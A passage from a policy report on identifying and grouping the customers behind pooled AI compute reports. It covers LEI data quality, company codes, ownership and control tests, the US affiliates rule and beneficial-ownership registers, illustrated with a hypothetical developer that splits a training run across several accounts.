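A lapse matters little for recognising a company. If a provider in Ireland and one in Japan report the same lapsed LEI, they have the same customer, and the US agencies accept that an unrenewed code can still identify an entity. But the details recorded under the code may be out of date. They show what the company certified at the last update and what the issuer could confirm then, and the company may since have moved, changed its name, been sold or closed down. A pooling body should therefore accept lapsed codes for adding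 up compute, but ask for fresh evidence before it relies on an old address or statement about ownership.

Duplicates are rarer. By August, issuers had marked 6,483 codes as duplicates, about 0.2% of all records, and were finding 17 or 18 more each month. The count covers only the duplicates someone has noticed. A duplicate would make a pooling body split one customer's total in two, as a second branch code would.

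### Corroboration and the 99.99 score

In mid-2026, GLEIF classed 87.9% of basic records as "fully corroborated", meaning the issuer had confirmed the name, address and other basic details from authoritative public sources. Issuers check the company's statements against sources on a list that GLEIF maintains (Kech 2026, *The LEI in Numbers*). Most of the remaining records rely partly or wholly on the company's own statements. Some belong to funds and trusts that don't have to file with a local register, so a missing label isn't necessarily suspicious.

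Full corroboration also doesn't show that a company is legitimate. The shell company behind account (d) could get the label in a day, because it exists, has a registered name, and has the same address in the LEI record as in the register, even if that address is a mailbox shared with a thousand other companies. The issuer has confirmed only that the two records agree. The register's accuracy depends on how carefully the registrar checks filings, and many registrars check very little.

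The same caution applies even more strongly to the data-quality score. The average score in August was 99.99 out of 100, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026). It has had little room to improve, since the first monthly result was already 99%, according to WatersTechnology's *GLEIF Launches Data Quality Program*. The score summarizes 193 checks for qualities such as completeness, consistency and validity. On average, fewer than 700 of the database's 3.4 million records failed each check.

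But the August report also counts 1,195,418 lapsed codes, while the score for "timeliness" is a perfect 100. More than a third of the active records can therefore be out of date without visibly lowering the score. The score measures how well issuers follow the system's rules for a record, so a correctly formatted but false record can pass.

User challenges give some idea of what the checks miss. Anyone may challenge an LEI record, and GLEIF writes that around 80% of challenges in August led to an update. Its table gives a lower figure of 69%, or 2,750 of the 3,990 challenges closed that month. Either way, users found thousands of entries that needed correcting in a database with a near-perfect score. Because people challenge the records they find suspicious, neither percentage shows how common errors are overall.

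Peixoto (2026), in *gleif_ownership*, found odder mistakes when preparing the data of 1 October 2026 for network research. Four organisations are listed as their own parent companies, and a few ownership shares are above 100%. These are only a handful of entries among hundreds of thousands, but a simple rule could have caught them, and a plausible false entry would be much harder to spot.

### Other codes for a company

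Most companies without an LEI have another code. The main alternatives differ in who issues them and what counts as one company.

| Code | Coverage | Cost to the company | Openness | After a merger | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEI | 3.1 million active codes worldwide | About $50–100 a year in the US | Free to look up, copy and reuse | The old code stays on file and can point to the acquirer | An issuer, against a register or legal documents |
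| National registration number | Nearly every incorporated company, but few trusts or informal groups | Part of the cost of incorporation | Varies, and some registers charge for access | The absorbed company's number closes | The registrar, with varying care |
| European Unique Identifier | Limited companies on registers in the European Economic Area | None | Free basic search | Follows the national number | The national registrar |
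| Tax number | Very wide, including sole traders | Usually none | Often confidential | Usually closes, and a restructured firm may need a new one | The tax authority |
| D-U-N-S number | Hundreds of millions of businesses | Usually none | Dun & Bradstreet sells access to the data | The firm keeps the history and updates the links | Dun & Bradstreet, a private company |
| OpenCorporates identifier | More than 200 million companies | None | Free to look up, with licences for bulk use | Follows the national number | OpenCorporates copies the register |

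Several of these codes are the national registration number with a prefix added. The number 3031657 means little alone, because many registers may have issued it. ISO 8000-116 adds a prefix for the place and the register, so US-DE.BER:3031657 can only be a company on Delaware's register. The European Unique Identifier and the OpenCorporates identifier work the same way. An LEI record also normally includes the register and the number. A pooling body could therefore accept any of the four and convert between them fairly reliably, if the report states which register the number comes from.

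The registration number should come from the company's home register. A Delaware company that does business in California also files there and receives a California number, so two providers could report different genuine numbers for the same customer, and their records would not match.

Tax numbers, which Egan and Heim suggested for their know-your-customer scheme, cover the most companies, but secrecy rules often stop authorities from publishing them or sending them abroad. In some countries, several companies in a group can also share one number for value-added tax. Dun & Bradstreet assigns D-U-N-S numbers to separate business sites as well as to companies, so one customer with offices in four cities may have four numbers. The US government replaced the D-U-N-S number with its own code for contractors in 2022, after years of complaints about depending on one vendor.

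The nine US agencies considered several alternatives to the LEI that commenters had proposed, including ISO 8000-116, federal tax numbers and Delaware file numbers. They chose the LEI because the law required a common, nonproprietary code under an open licence. This is also a good argument for using the LEI in an international pool, because no country will want to pay another country's data vendor. It doesn't answer the commenters' complaint that few small firms, non-profits and foreign entities have an LEI. It may be sensible for a compute report to always give the customer's home registration number, and to add the LEI if the customer has one.

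### Mapping tables

If one country's providers report LEIs and another's report registration numbers, the pooling body needs a mapping table. The simplest kind is a two-column file in which each row pairs a company's code in one system with its code in another. The body looks up the registration number, finds the LEI beside it and adds together the compute reported under the two codes.

GLEIF certifies the methods that other organisations use to build such tables, free of charge, and publishes the results. GLEIF's *LEI Mapping* dates the first table to February 2018, when the payments network SWIFT matched its bank codes to LEIs. Tables for securities numbers, S&P company codes and OpenCorporates identifiers followed. A monthly table for codes from Qichacha, a Chinese company-data firm, has been available since April 2025 and could help to identify Chinese customers whose LEI records are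 out of date.

A table can only pair companies that appear in both systems. According to BIIA's *LEI-mapping capability enhanced as LEI data links to corresponding records*, the OpenCorporates table covered just over half of all LEIs when it began in 2023, partly because funds and some other LEI holders are not in company registers. Errors also accumulate when a match passes through several tables. If each of two tables is right 98% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a link that needs both is right about 96% of the time. Pairings can also become outdated when companies merge or re-register, so the body should record the date of the table it used.

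In June, GLEIF (2026) and the research group Global Energy Monitor completed a mapping between LEIs and the group's codes for the owners of energy assets such as power stations, mines and pipelines, which links companies to physical sites. An equivalent for data centres would help a pooling body notice when several companies report on the same building, but nobody appears to have made one.

### The verifiable LEI

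An LEI is public, so quoting one doesn't prove any connection to the company it identifies. Anybody could open a cloud account and enter the BBC's code. The verifiable LEI (vLEI), which ISO standardised in 2024, is meant to solve this problem.

It works through a chain of digital credentials. GLEIF vouches for a set of qualified issuers. One of these issuers checks a company and gives it a credential that contains its LEI. The company, or the issuer on its behalf, then gives named people credentials that state the role in which each may act. When Alder's head of infrastructure signs a contract for chips, the provider's software can check the signature, confirm that Alder granted the role and follow the chain back to GLEIF. If the head of infrastructure leaves, the credential can be revoked and later checks will fail.

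So far, the uses of the verifiable LEI (vLEI) have little to do with compute. Asset Servicing Times' *GLEIF qualifies TrustAsia as vLEI Issuer* reports that a newly qualified issuer plans to explore signed PDF documents and labels that show where digital content came from. *GLEIF brings verifiable LEI framework to question of AI governance* (McConvey, 2026) introduces an interview with GLEIF's chief executive about keeping AI agents tied to whoever delegated authority to them. That may become relevant to providers soon if customers let software agents order chips on their own.

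For a pooling body, the main benefit of the vLEI would be protection against impersonation. Without it, a developer could rent chips in the name of an innocent company, and the developer's compute would be added to the wrong total. The vLEI would not detect a willing front, because the nominee who runs the shell company behind account (d) is entitled to sign for it and would pass every check.

### Five codes for Alder

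Suppose all five account holders in the Alder example have current, fully corroborated LEIs, and every provider reports them correctly. The pooling body looks up the codes and finds five real companies, each still well below the aggregation threshold. The LEI record of the subsidiary with account (b) may also name Alder as its accounting parent, but that link is separate from the code.

If Alder had instead opened three of the accounts in its own name, in three countries with three spellings, a single LEI would link them and bring the total over the threshold. Codes would also prevent a training run from being added to the file of an unrelated bakery called Alder, and would distinguish the two Megaspeed companies that share an alias on the US Entity List.

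As the example stands, however, each account has a different holder, so exact matching on the LEI would not combine any of them. Better renewal rates, cleaner records and a vLEI for every signatory would not change the five totals.

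## Parent, owner and controller

The five companies that hold accounts for Alder's training run each have a different code. To add up their compute, a pooling body needs evidence that Alder owns or controls at least some of the others, and it must first define "owns or controls". Accountants, sanctions officials and banks each define this for their own purposes, so a company can be a subsidiary under one definition and independent under another.

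### Four tests

| Test | What joins two companies | Original purpose | Treatment of chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting consolidation | One includes the other in its financial statements | Showing investors the finances of a whole group | Follows control down any number of levels |
| 50% ownership | One owns at least half of the other | Stopping people under sanctions from trading through subsidiaries | Follows the chain while every link is at least 50% |
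| 25% ownership by a person | The same individual owns at least a quarter of each | Finding the people behind a customer | Varies, and often multiplies the percentages |
| Control by other means | One can direct the other, for example by appointing its board | Catching arrangements that a count of shares would miss | Asks at each level who can give instructions |

A company that controls another generally has to publish consolidated accounts, which treat the two as one business. The overseers of the LEI chose this test in 2016 for recording parents, and GLEIF's *ROC Policy on Level 2 Data* gives their reasons. The definitions apply to banks and other businesses alike, American and international rules had become more similar, and outside auditors periodically review how companies apply the definitions. The overseers knew that the definitions were meant for a different purpose, informing investors,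 but thought the practical advantages outweighed this. The test would appeal to a pooling body mainly because somebody has already worked out who controls whom and an auditor has often checked the answer. However, many private companies do not publish accounts.

The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, uses the 50% test. If people under sanctions own half or more of a company, the same sanctions apply to the company, even if it is not on any official list.

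The 25% test comes from efforts to identify customers. The Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal for cloud providers defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owned or controlled at least 25% of a customer, or who exercised "substantial control" over it. A pooling body could use records of beneficial owners to link two companies only if the same person was listed for both.

A person may have "substantial control" of a business while owning few or no shares, for example through the power to choose most of its board or a contract to run it. An ownership percentage does not measure this kind of control, and the proposal's definitions do not explain what makes control substantial. Two providers could therefore examine the same customer carefully and name different people as having it.

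The threshold also determines how many owners a company can have. Only one shareholder can hold more than half of the shares, but two can hold exactly half each, and four can hold a quarter each. An equal joint venture between two AI developers therefore has two owners under OFAC's test, which requires a share of at least half. It may have no accounting parent if neither partner can direct it without the other's agreement.

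### Chains of holdings

Companies often own shares through other companies. Suppose that each company in a chain owns 51% of the next. Multiplying the percentages gives the top company an effective stake of 26% in the second company below it, 13% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Accountants would normally treat the whole chain as one group, because each company controls the one beneath it. OFAC's method also covers the whole chain. An investigator who multiplied the percentages and applied a 25% cutoff would miss the third and fourth companies.

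OFAC's method can give odd results near the threshold. OFAC counts an indirect holding only if it runs through companies in which sanctioned persons together own at least 50%. In one of OFAC's examples, a sanctioned person owns 50% of Entity A, which owns 50% of Entity B. The sanctions cover B, although multiplying the two stakes gives the person only 25% of it. But if the person owned 49% of A, and A owned all of B, OFAC would count no indirect holding in B, while multiplication would give 49%.

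Commerce's definition of a beneficial owner does not explain how to count shares held through another company. If a person owns 60% of a firm that owns 30% of a customer, multiplying the stakes gives 18%, which is below the threshold. A provider could also reason that the person controls the firm, and through it the whole 30% stake, which would make the person a beneficial owner. Governments that pooled their reports would have to agree on one method, or their providers would correctly list different owners for the same company.

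### Control through contracts

Under US accounting rules, a company may have to consolidate another without owning a majority of its shares, or any at all. The usual case is a variable interest entity, a business controlled through contracts or other financial ties instead of votes. According to *Spotlight on Consolidation*, a guide from the accounting firm Weaver, the company that consolidates the entity is the one that has both the power to direct the activities that most affect its economic performance and a significant stake in its benefits and losses. The rules for ordinary companies also make some allowance for contracts. The text in Deloitte's *Voting Interest Entity Model* provides for control "through means other than through ownership of a majority voting interest" and refers to separate rules for entities controlled by contract.

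Chinese internet groups listed abroad, including Alibaba, have long used variable interest entities because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of some internet businesses. Chinese shareholders own the company that holds the licence, while contracts give the listed group control and most of the profits. The listed group consolidates the licence holder in its accounts, but the two companies are unconnected under the 50% test, and under the 25% test a provider might record the Chinese shareholders as the owners and omit the group.

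An AI developer could end up with a similar structure for ordinary financial reasons. Investors might own a company that borrows money to buy chips, while the developer decides what the chips do and guarantees the debt. Depending on the terms, the developer might have to consolidate that company in its accounts, and a pooling body that followed accounting parents would then link the two.

An exception for private companies makes this less dependable. According to IAS Plus' *FASB finalizes targeted amendments to the related-party guidance for variable interest entities*, private companies under common control may choose not to apply the variable interest rules to one another. If a founder personally owned both a developer and a company that rented chips for it, the developer could properly leave the chip company out of its accounts. If another founder with identical contracts chose to apply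 the rules, the pooling body would see one group instead of two separate companies.

### Parent data in LEI records

LEI records include Level 2 data, which covers relationships between companies. Since May 2017, issuers have asked each company for its direct and ultimate accounting parents. *Transforming Data into Opportunities* (Manolova, 2025) defines the direct accounting parent as the lowest-level company that consolidates the entity. The ultimate accounting parent is the company at the top, which has no parent. If Alder owned its subsidiary through a holding company, the holding company would normally be the direct parent and Alder the ultimate one.

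A record identifies a parent by its LEI. A company that does not supply one must choose a reason from a short list. GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* lists the codes, and LEIReg's *Definitions of the reasons for opting out of reporting parent relationships* explains most of them.

| Code in the record | Meaning | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| NATURAL_PERSONS | People control the company, with no consolidating company in between | Who the people are |
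| NON_CONSOLIDATING | Other organisations control it but do not prepare consolidated accounts that include it | Which organisations they are |
| NO_KNOWN_PERSON | Nobody is known to control it, for example because it has many small shareholders | Possibly nothing |
| NO_LEI | It has a parent without an LEI | Which company the parent is |
| NON_PUBLIC | It cannot or will not disclose the relationship | Which company the parent is |

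The last reason is easy to use. It applies when legal restrictions limit disclosure, when disclosure would harm the company or its parent, or when the parent has not consented. A company can get and renew an LEI without disclosing a relationship that isn't public.

The overseers ran a pilot that collected some details about parents without an LEI and gave each one a provisional identifier. They ended it in 2021, according to A-Team Insight. The data would have been useful to a pooling body, since a name and a country are often enough to start a search.

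Few companies name a parent. In the second quarter of 2026, GLEIF found the following.

| What the company reported about its direct parent | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| A parent with an LEI | 4% |
| A parent without an LEI | 4% |
| No parent under the accounting definition | 89% |
| Information withheld as non-public | 3% |

The figures for ultimate parents are almost the same, with 88% reporting none and 4% withholding the information.

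The 89% combines the first three reasons in the list of codes, so it is not the share of independent companies. It includes both a developer with thousands of small shareholders and a company whose only shareholder is its founder. If the founder owns a second company, that one is included too, and nothing in either record connects the two. The figure also includes companies under investment funds, because funds usually record what their holdings are worth and do not merge the companies' accounts with their own. A fund can therefore own 80% of a business and still not be its accounting parent.

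GLEIF's downloadable file lists each company's reason for not reporting a parent, so a pooling body could treat companies differently depending on the reason. NO_KNOWN_PERSON is mild evidence that a company is independent, whereas NATURAL_PERSONS and NON_CONSOLIDATING mean that it has a controller whose name the body has to find elsewhere. Open Ownership points out that LEI parent data are not beneficial-ownership data, because they do not identify the people at the end of an ownership chain.

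GLEIF's count of records with "complete parent information" can mislead because it includes records where the company gave a permitted reason for not naming a parent. In August 2026, the count was 3,210,747 records, about 94% of the total, but only 141,155 records, about 4%, named a parent or head office. For most of the rest, the company had given a permitted reason instead. The number of records naming a parent or head office had risen by about 4% since the previous October, while the total number of records had grown by roughly 10%.

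When a company names a parent, the issuer looks for confirmation in public documents, such as the list of subsidiaries in audited accounts. By mid-2026 issuers had fully corroborated 51.2% of direct-parent relationships and partly corroborated 6.2%. The other 42.6% depended on the company's word alone. For ultimate parents, the figures were 52.3%, 6.0% and 41.7%. Counting the LEI holders that name no parent, only about one holder in fifty has a fully corroborated direct parent on record.

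Automated checks catch some contradictions. Manolova describes checks for circular ownership and for companies whose reported ultimate parent differs from their direct parent's. GLEIF has also tried using language models to extract subsidiaries from annual reports. The models found about as many companies as people did, and often found ones people had missed. This could help with groups that publish a full list of subsidiaries, though a private developer may not publish an annual report. In their *User Survey on Level 2 Data*, ROC and GLEIF have asked for feedback that may lead to proposals for better coverage, so these numbers could improve.

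### A CoreWeave financing subsidiary

CoreWeave is an American company that rents out AI chips and often borrows money through subsidiaries. LEI Register's *CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII, LLC* reproduces the record of one of these subsidiaries as of April 2026.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Created | 8 May 2025, in Delaware |
| Legal address | Care of a registered agent at 1209 Orange Street, Wilmington |
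| Headquarters | Livingston, New Jersey |
| Direct parent | Not named (NO_LEI) |
| Ultimate parent | CoreWeave, Inc. |

The missing company is probably CCAC VII Holdco LLC. In CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), the subsidiary is the borrower, CoreWeave, Inc. is the guarantor and CCAC VII Holdco is the "Pledgor". In loans like this, the pledgor is usually the borrower's immediate owner, which offers its shares in the borrower as security. A later loan, for $3.1 billion in May 2026, seems to have had a similar structure. CoreWeave (2026) calls the borrower, another Delaware company, an "indirect subsidiary".

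The gap in the record does little harm because the ultimate parent is still listed. If the subsidiary and CoreWeave, Inc. both appeared in compute reports, a pooling body could link them through the ultimate-parent field. LEI Register's *COREWEAVE, INC* shows no direct subsidiaries, so a search that started with the parent and followed direct links down would find nothing. GLEIF also checks that a company and its direct parent report the same ultimate parent, but it can't do so here because the direct parent has no record.

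The two records also have the same legal address, but it belongs to a registered agent, which accepts legal documents for many companies. Linking companies by that address would add many unrelated ones to CoreWeave's group. The shared headquarters in Livingston is better evidence of a connection.

Three weeks after the subsidiary got its LEI, CoreWeave (2025) announced a $2.6 billion loan that would help it deliver services for OpenAI. MUFG Bank had a role in both that loan and the subsidiary's credit agreement, so the two may be the same borrowing. If so, the subsidiary's chips serve OpenAI, but neither parent field would list OpenAI because it is a customer of the group, not its owner. The record is most useful to a pooling body on the supply side, where it can show that two companies reporting the same machines belong to one provider.

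### The affiliates rule

Until September 2025, a company's place on the US Entity List affected its branches in the same country but not its subsidiaries, because those were legally distinct. A listed company could therefore keep buying through a new foreign subsidiary until officials listed that one too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the affiliates rule, automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed entities. The bureau copied the threshold from OFAC so that exporters could use checks many already carried out.

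The rule adds together the shares of all listed owners. In the bureau's example, two listed companies, A and B, own 35% and 15% of Company C. Together they own half, so the restrictions apply to C, and exporters must follow the stricter of the two owners' licence requirements. C owns half of Company D, so the restrictions also apply to D, although A and B's combined effective stake in D is only 25%.

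Adding shares this way suits a ban, because a government that distrusts both A and B has good reason to distrust a company they own together. It would work badly for assigning compute to developers. A and B may be competitors who have never worked together, and their combined 50% is no reason to count C's training runs in either one's total. A pooling body should add shares only when they belong to the same developer. If Alder held 30% of a company directly and another 25% through a wholly owned subsidiary, the right figure would be 55%.

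Smaller stakes and shared board members do not trigger the affiliates rule. The bureau calls each of these a "Red Flag", and an exporter who sees one has to investigate further. An exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of a customer, but can't find out how much, has to settle the question or obtain a licence, unless an exception applies. A pooling body could usefully copy this approach by keeping a link with an unknown percentage on file and marking it as unresolved. Many databases would omit such a link, and an analyst would take that to mean there was no ownership.

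Checking ownership percentages is a lot of work. Paul, Weiss (2025) warn that exporters can no longer rely on checking names against a list, because the government's screening list will not include the affiliates. They also note that the affiliates rule, unlike OFAC's, does not reach companies in the United States. In *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* (2025), Squire Patton Boggs expects layered Chinese ownership to be especially hard to trace, and puts the Chinese share of the Entity List at more than 70%. The bureau expected only a few hundred additional licence applications a year, but exporters would have to check the ownership of far more customers than that.

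The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it from 10 November 2025 (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025) and later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Until then, the Entity List will not cover a new subsidiary of a listed company such as Megaspeed unless officials add it by name. The remote-access rule of November 2026, which depends on headquarters and ultimate parents, applies separately.

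### The tests applied to Alder

| Account | Accounting consolidation | 50% ownership | 25% ownership by a person | Control by other means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Wholly owned subsidiary | Joined to Alder | Joined | Not joined, because nobody owns 25% of Alder | Joined |
| (c) Company 40% owned by a firm in which Alder holds 60% | Perhaps joined | Not joined, because one link is only 40% | Not joined | Joined, because Alder appoints most of the board |
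| (d) Shell company with a nominee shareholder | Joined if Alder declares it | Joined if someone discovers the nominee arrangement | Not joined, and the record probably names the nominee | Joined if someone discovers the nominee arrangement |
| (e) Reseller | Not joined | Not joined | Not joined, because the reseller has its own owners | Not joined, because a customer does not control its supplier |

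The result for account (c) depends heavily on the choice of test. Multiplication gives Alder an effective stake of 60% × 40% = 24%, just below a quarter. A beneficial-ownership check would not count Alder even at 26%, because Alder is a company. Alder's largest shareholder holds at most 10% of it, and so has an effective stake of no more than 2.4%. Under the 50% test, the chain runs from Alder to the firm and stops there, because the firm holds only 40% of the company with the account.

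Alder may still have to include the company in its consolidated accounts, because it controls the firm that appoints most of the company's board. It probably has to if the board decides how the company spends its money and uses its computers, and the other shareholders cannot easily take away the firm's right to appoint. An auditor would need to read the shareholders' agreement, and two auditors might disagree.

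If a rival developer owned the other 60% of the company, the 50% test would join the company to the rival, and a training run that Alder directs would count towards the rival's total. The pooling body would miss the link to Alder and wrongly merge the company with the rival, even though the ownership percentage it used was correct.

Account (d) is difficult because the evidence linking it to Alder is hidden. An honest accountant who knew of the nominee arrangement would treat the shell as Alder's. But the shell can report NATURAL_PERSONS in its LEI record, and the share register will appear to support this. A government's choice of test makes no difference until somebody finds the agreement between Alder and the nominee.

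The compute totals depend on these answers. With the 25% test alone, the pooling body sees five separate customers. With the 50% test, it joins (a) and (b), but it needs three accounts to pass the aggregation threshold. If it also accepts the board appointments as control over (c), it adds the third account and acts. It doesn't need to discover the nominee or learn who buys from the reseller, but somebody has to report the right to appoint the board, because share percentages alone would not reveal it.

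### Developers without a large owner

If a pooling body joined two customers only when their records had a beneficial owner in common, it would fail to join even Alder and its wholly owned subsidiary, the easiest pair in the example. The subsidiary's ultimate owners are Alder's many shareholders, none of whom reaches 25%, so neither record would list a beneficial owner to match.

Adding people with "substantial control" only partly solves this. One provider might name Alder's chief executive for account (a), while another names the subsidiary's local director for (b). Both answers are defensible, but they don't match, and neither names the developer, which the body is trying to find. A search should therefore record the highest company with control as well as any individuals behind it. For both accounts, that company is Alder.

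This error would probably be most common among the developers that matter most, those doing very large training runs. These runs are expensive, and a company that has raised the money from many investors is less likely to have one owner with a quarter of the shares.

### Rivals with the same investor

Suppose two competing developers, Birch and Cedar, have 6×10²⁵ FLOP each, and one investor owns 30% of both but runs neither. A body that grouped companies whenever the same investor owned at least 25% of each would report Birch and Cedar as a single developer with 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP, and would ask about a training run that never took place.

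The error can spread. If another investor owns 25% of Cedar and 25% of a third developer, the same rule puts all three companies into one group, although Birch and the third developer have no investor in common. A few active investors could put much of an industry into one group. Lowering the threshold to catch more hidden links would make the error worse, because each company could then have more qualifying owners.

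Consolidation mostly avoids this problem, since a 30% shareholder with no other rights does not normally consolidate either company. But it also misses cases where the investor does run both developers as one project, particularly if the investor is a person or a fund and so files no consolidated accounts. It is therefore better to treat a common investor as a reason to ask whether Birch and Cedar share staff, code or model weights. If they share none of these, their totals should stay separate even if the investor later buys a majority of both, because the pooling body counts the compute of whoever directs a training run, and Birch and Cedar would still direct their own runs.

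## What beneficial-ownership registers record and where they fail

The shell company behind account (d) has a single shareholder on paper, a nominee who holds the shares for Alder. A pooling body that wanted to find the real owner would probably start with a beneficial-ownership register, an official list of the people who own or control companies. Many governments have set up such registers in the past ten years to help find money launderers and tax evaders, not to identify AI developers.

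### How a register works

In most countries, a company identifies its own beneficial owners (usually anyone with about a quarter of the shares or some other means of control), collects their details and sends them to a registrar. An accountant or company-formation agent often does the paperwork. If an owner changes, the company has to file again.

A registrar is poorly placed to check what a company reports, because the company is often its only source and may have something to hide. A tax office, by contrast, can compare a person's return with what employers and banks have reported.

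| | United States, since August 2026 | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Foreign companies registered to do business in a US state | Nearly all companies | Companies and other legal entities, in 27 national registers |
| What they file | Name, date of birth, address and identity-document number of each non-US owner | Name, date of birth, nationality, address and type of control | Similar details, with the nature and size of the interest |
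| Who checks | Nobody routinely | The registrar or an approved agent checks identities | Varies by country, and banks must report discrepancies |
| Who may look | Approved government agencies, and banks with the company's consent | Anyone, though some details stay private | Authorities, banks, and people with a "legitimate interest" |

The information in a register limits what a pooling body could do with an entry. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) lists what a US filing contains about each owner, and the list includes neither the size of the owner's stake nor any intermediate companies. An investigator could learn from the filing that a person owns or controls a company, but not how. The UK register gives percentages only in bands. The 40% stake in the company with account (c) would appear as "more than 25% but not more than 50%", which is too imprecise to calculate a stake held through a chain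 of companies.

The UK register suits a pooling body better than most registers in one way, because it names a company's owner, and not the individuals behind that owner, if the owner is a British company or is listed on certain stock exchanges. If Alder were British, the entry for its wholly owned subsidiary would name Alder, even though no individual owns a quarter of Alder.

Both countries also assign codes to people. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that keeps the American register, issues identifiers that owners can use in place of their personal details. Companies House, the UK registrar, gives a personal code to everyone who passes its identity check. Such a code could connect two shell companies that use the same nominee, even if one filing lists him as "Jon" and the other as "Jonathan". Neither country publishes the codes, so a pooling body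 would need the registrar's help to use them.

### Coverage: the American exemption

Congress created the US register through the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, and companies began filing in January 2024. The original rules covered about 32.5 million companies and exempted 23 categories, mostly because other regulators already collected similar information. One exemption was for large operating companies, those with more than 20 full-time US employees, more than $5 million in US sales and a US office. Their wholly owned subsidiaries were exempt too. An American developer the size of Alder and its subsidiary with account (b) would therefore probably never have filed. The register was for companies like the shell behind account (d), which has no staff and no obvious business.

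In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all domestic companies, and American owners of foreign companies, from the US beneficial-ownership register. According to GAO, that left about 124,000 companies that had to file. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026.

Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that the only companies that must still file are those formed under foreign law and registered to do business in a US state, unless another exemption applies. They report only their non-American owners, so a registered Cayman company whose owners are all American must file a report but names none of them. A foreign shell company that rents chips in Virginia over the internet may have no reason to register in any state, in which case it files nothing.

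State records do not fill the gap. In *Corporate Transparency* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found that most states require companies to file reports that may name officers, directors or managers, but these people may not own or control the company. States also differ in what information they require. GAO recommended that the Treasury find ways to address the risks of the exemption and give law enforcement useful information about them, but the Treasury disagreed.

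The case for the exemption is that tens of millions of small businesses had to file personal details with the government, though very few had anything to do with crime. Many commenters on the 2025 rule worried about privacy and the security of the database, and asked FinCEN to delete the data it already held. But the burden on small businesses hardly matters for compute reporting, because a rule limited to companies that rent thousands of advanced chips would affect very few of them.

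FinCEN has agreed to the deletion. It plans to go through the database once and remove, as far as practicable, any information the new rule would not have required. As of March 2026, the database held about 16.4 million reports, about 15,000 of them from foreign companies, so the deletion would leave fewer than one report in a thousand. Domestic companies' reports still have some value to a pooling body, because a shell company formed in 2023 may well have filed in 2024.

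It is unclear how much longer the records will be available. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that a group of states has asked a court to stop FinCEN from deleting them while it hears their challenge, and that FinCEN may or may not have begun. FinCEN also needs permission from the National Archives to dispose of the records. Public comment on its request closed on 30 November 2026, and *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), a critical commentary on the American exemptions, found no decision the next day.

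### The Financial Action Task Force's rating

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grades each country on its anti-money-laundering laws and on how well they work. FATF (2026) evaluated the United States based on a visit in March 2026. It rated the effectiveness of American measures on company ownership transparency as Low, according to Pycraft, who quotes the report at length.

| Year of FATF report | American law on company ownership | Effectiveness in practice |
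|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Non-compliant | Low |
| 2024 | Largely compliant | Not graded again |
| 2026 | Partially compliant | Low |

FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) announced the upgrade less than three months after companies began to file. Within a year, the Treasury had exempted nearly all of them. The 2026 report notes that American reporting "does not cover domestic legal entities" and that nobody checks what companies submit. It also compares the 32 million companies that Congress's scheme was meant to cover with the estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year that it now covers.

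In the rest of the evaluation, the United States did well on nine of the eleven outcomes that FATF grades, and FATF described the country's financial system as mature and highly capable. The assessors accepted that American investigators can find beneficial owners in complex cases, but they criticized the information as scattered and slow to arrive, which makes it hard to look for suspicious companies systematically. A pooling body would need to search this way because it would have a list of customers and no suspect, and could hardly open a full criminal investigation into each one.

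FATF has placed the United States in "enhanced follow-up", with three years to complete a list of recommended actions. One is to give federal authorities prompt access to ownership information on domestic companies. Enhanced follow-up carries no automatic penalty and is separate from FATF's better-known grey list. The assessors considered only the measures in place when they visited in March, before the final rule and the request to dispose of the filings, so the rating is probably more favourable than current measures justify.

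### Access to the American filings

The American register has never been open to the public. The law gives access to federal agencies engaged in national security, intelligence or law enforcement, to state and local police, to certain regulators, and to banks whose customers consent. A federal agency may also request information on behalf of a foreign police force, prosecutor or judge.

Before an agency can search the register, it has to sign an agreement with FinCEN, describe how it will protect the data, and have its head certify that these protections meet the rules. GAO found that few agencies had completed these steps by the spring of 2026. FinCEN admitted six law-enforcement agencies to a pilot. The Postal Inspection Service and the tax authority's criminal investigators gave up their access in the summer of 2025, and the FBI's agreement expired in February 2026 without renewal. FinCEN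 was processing requests from another 22 agencies in August 2025, but by the end of March 2026 only the Treasury's Office of Investment Security, which examines foreign investments for security risks, had a completed agreement. Its work is closer than most police work to what a compute scheme would need, so its admission is a mildly encouraging precedent.

The pilot agencies ran more searches each month from June to September 2024. Searches then fell sharply in October and generally stayed low until March 2026. FinCEN officials blame lawsuits, changes to the programme and the exemption of domestic companies. These can explain why use stayed low, but the first of the court orders they mention came in December, two months after searches fell, so something else must have caused the initial drop.

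An international agency can't use any of these routes directly. A pooling body would have to persuade a police force or prosecutor in one of its member countries to make a request, and a US federal agency to pass it on. FinCEN planned to handle foreign requests in a later phase of its programme, but it has postponed that phase along with the others. It would be simpler for an American agency with access to search the register itself. The pooling body could send it two customer names and ask whether the same person is behind both, and the agency could answer yes or no without sending any personal data abroad. Congress might have to widen the law before an agency could use the register for this, unless the work counted as national security.

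### Access in Europe after November 2022

European registers cover far more companies, and the dispute there has been about who may read them. A 2018 EU directive required member states to let the public see who owned a company. In Luxembourg, the company Sovim and a businessman known in the proceedings as WM asked the registrar to hide their details. Their cases went to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled on 22 November 2022 in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*.

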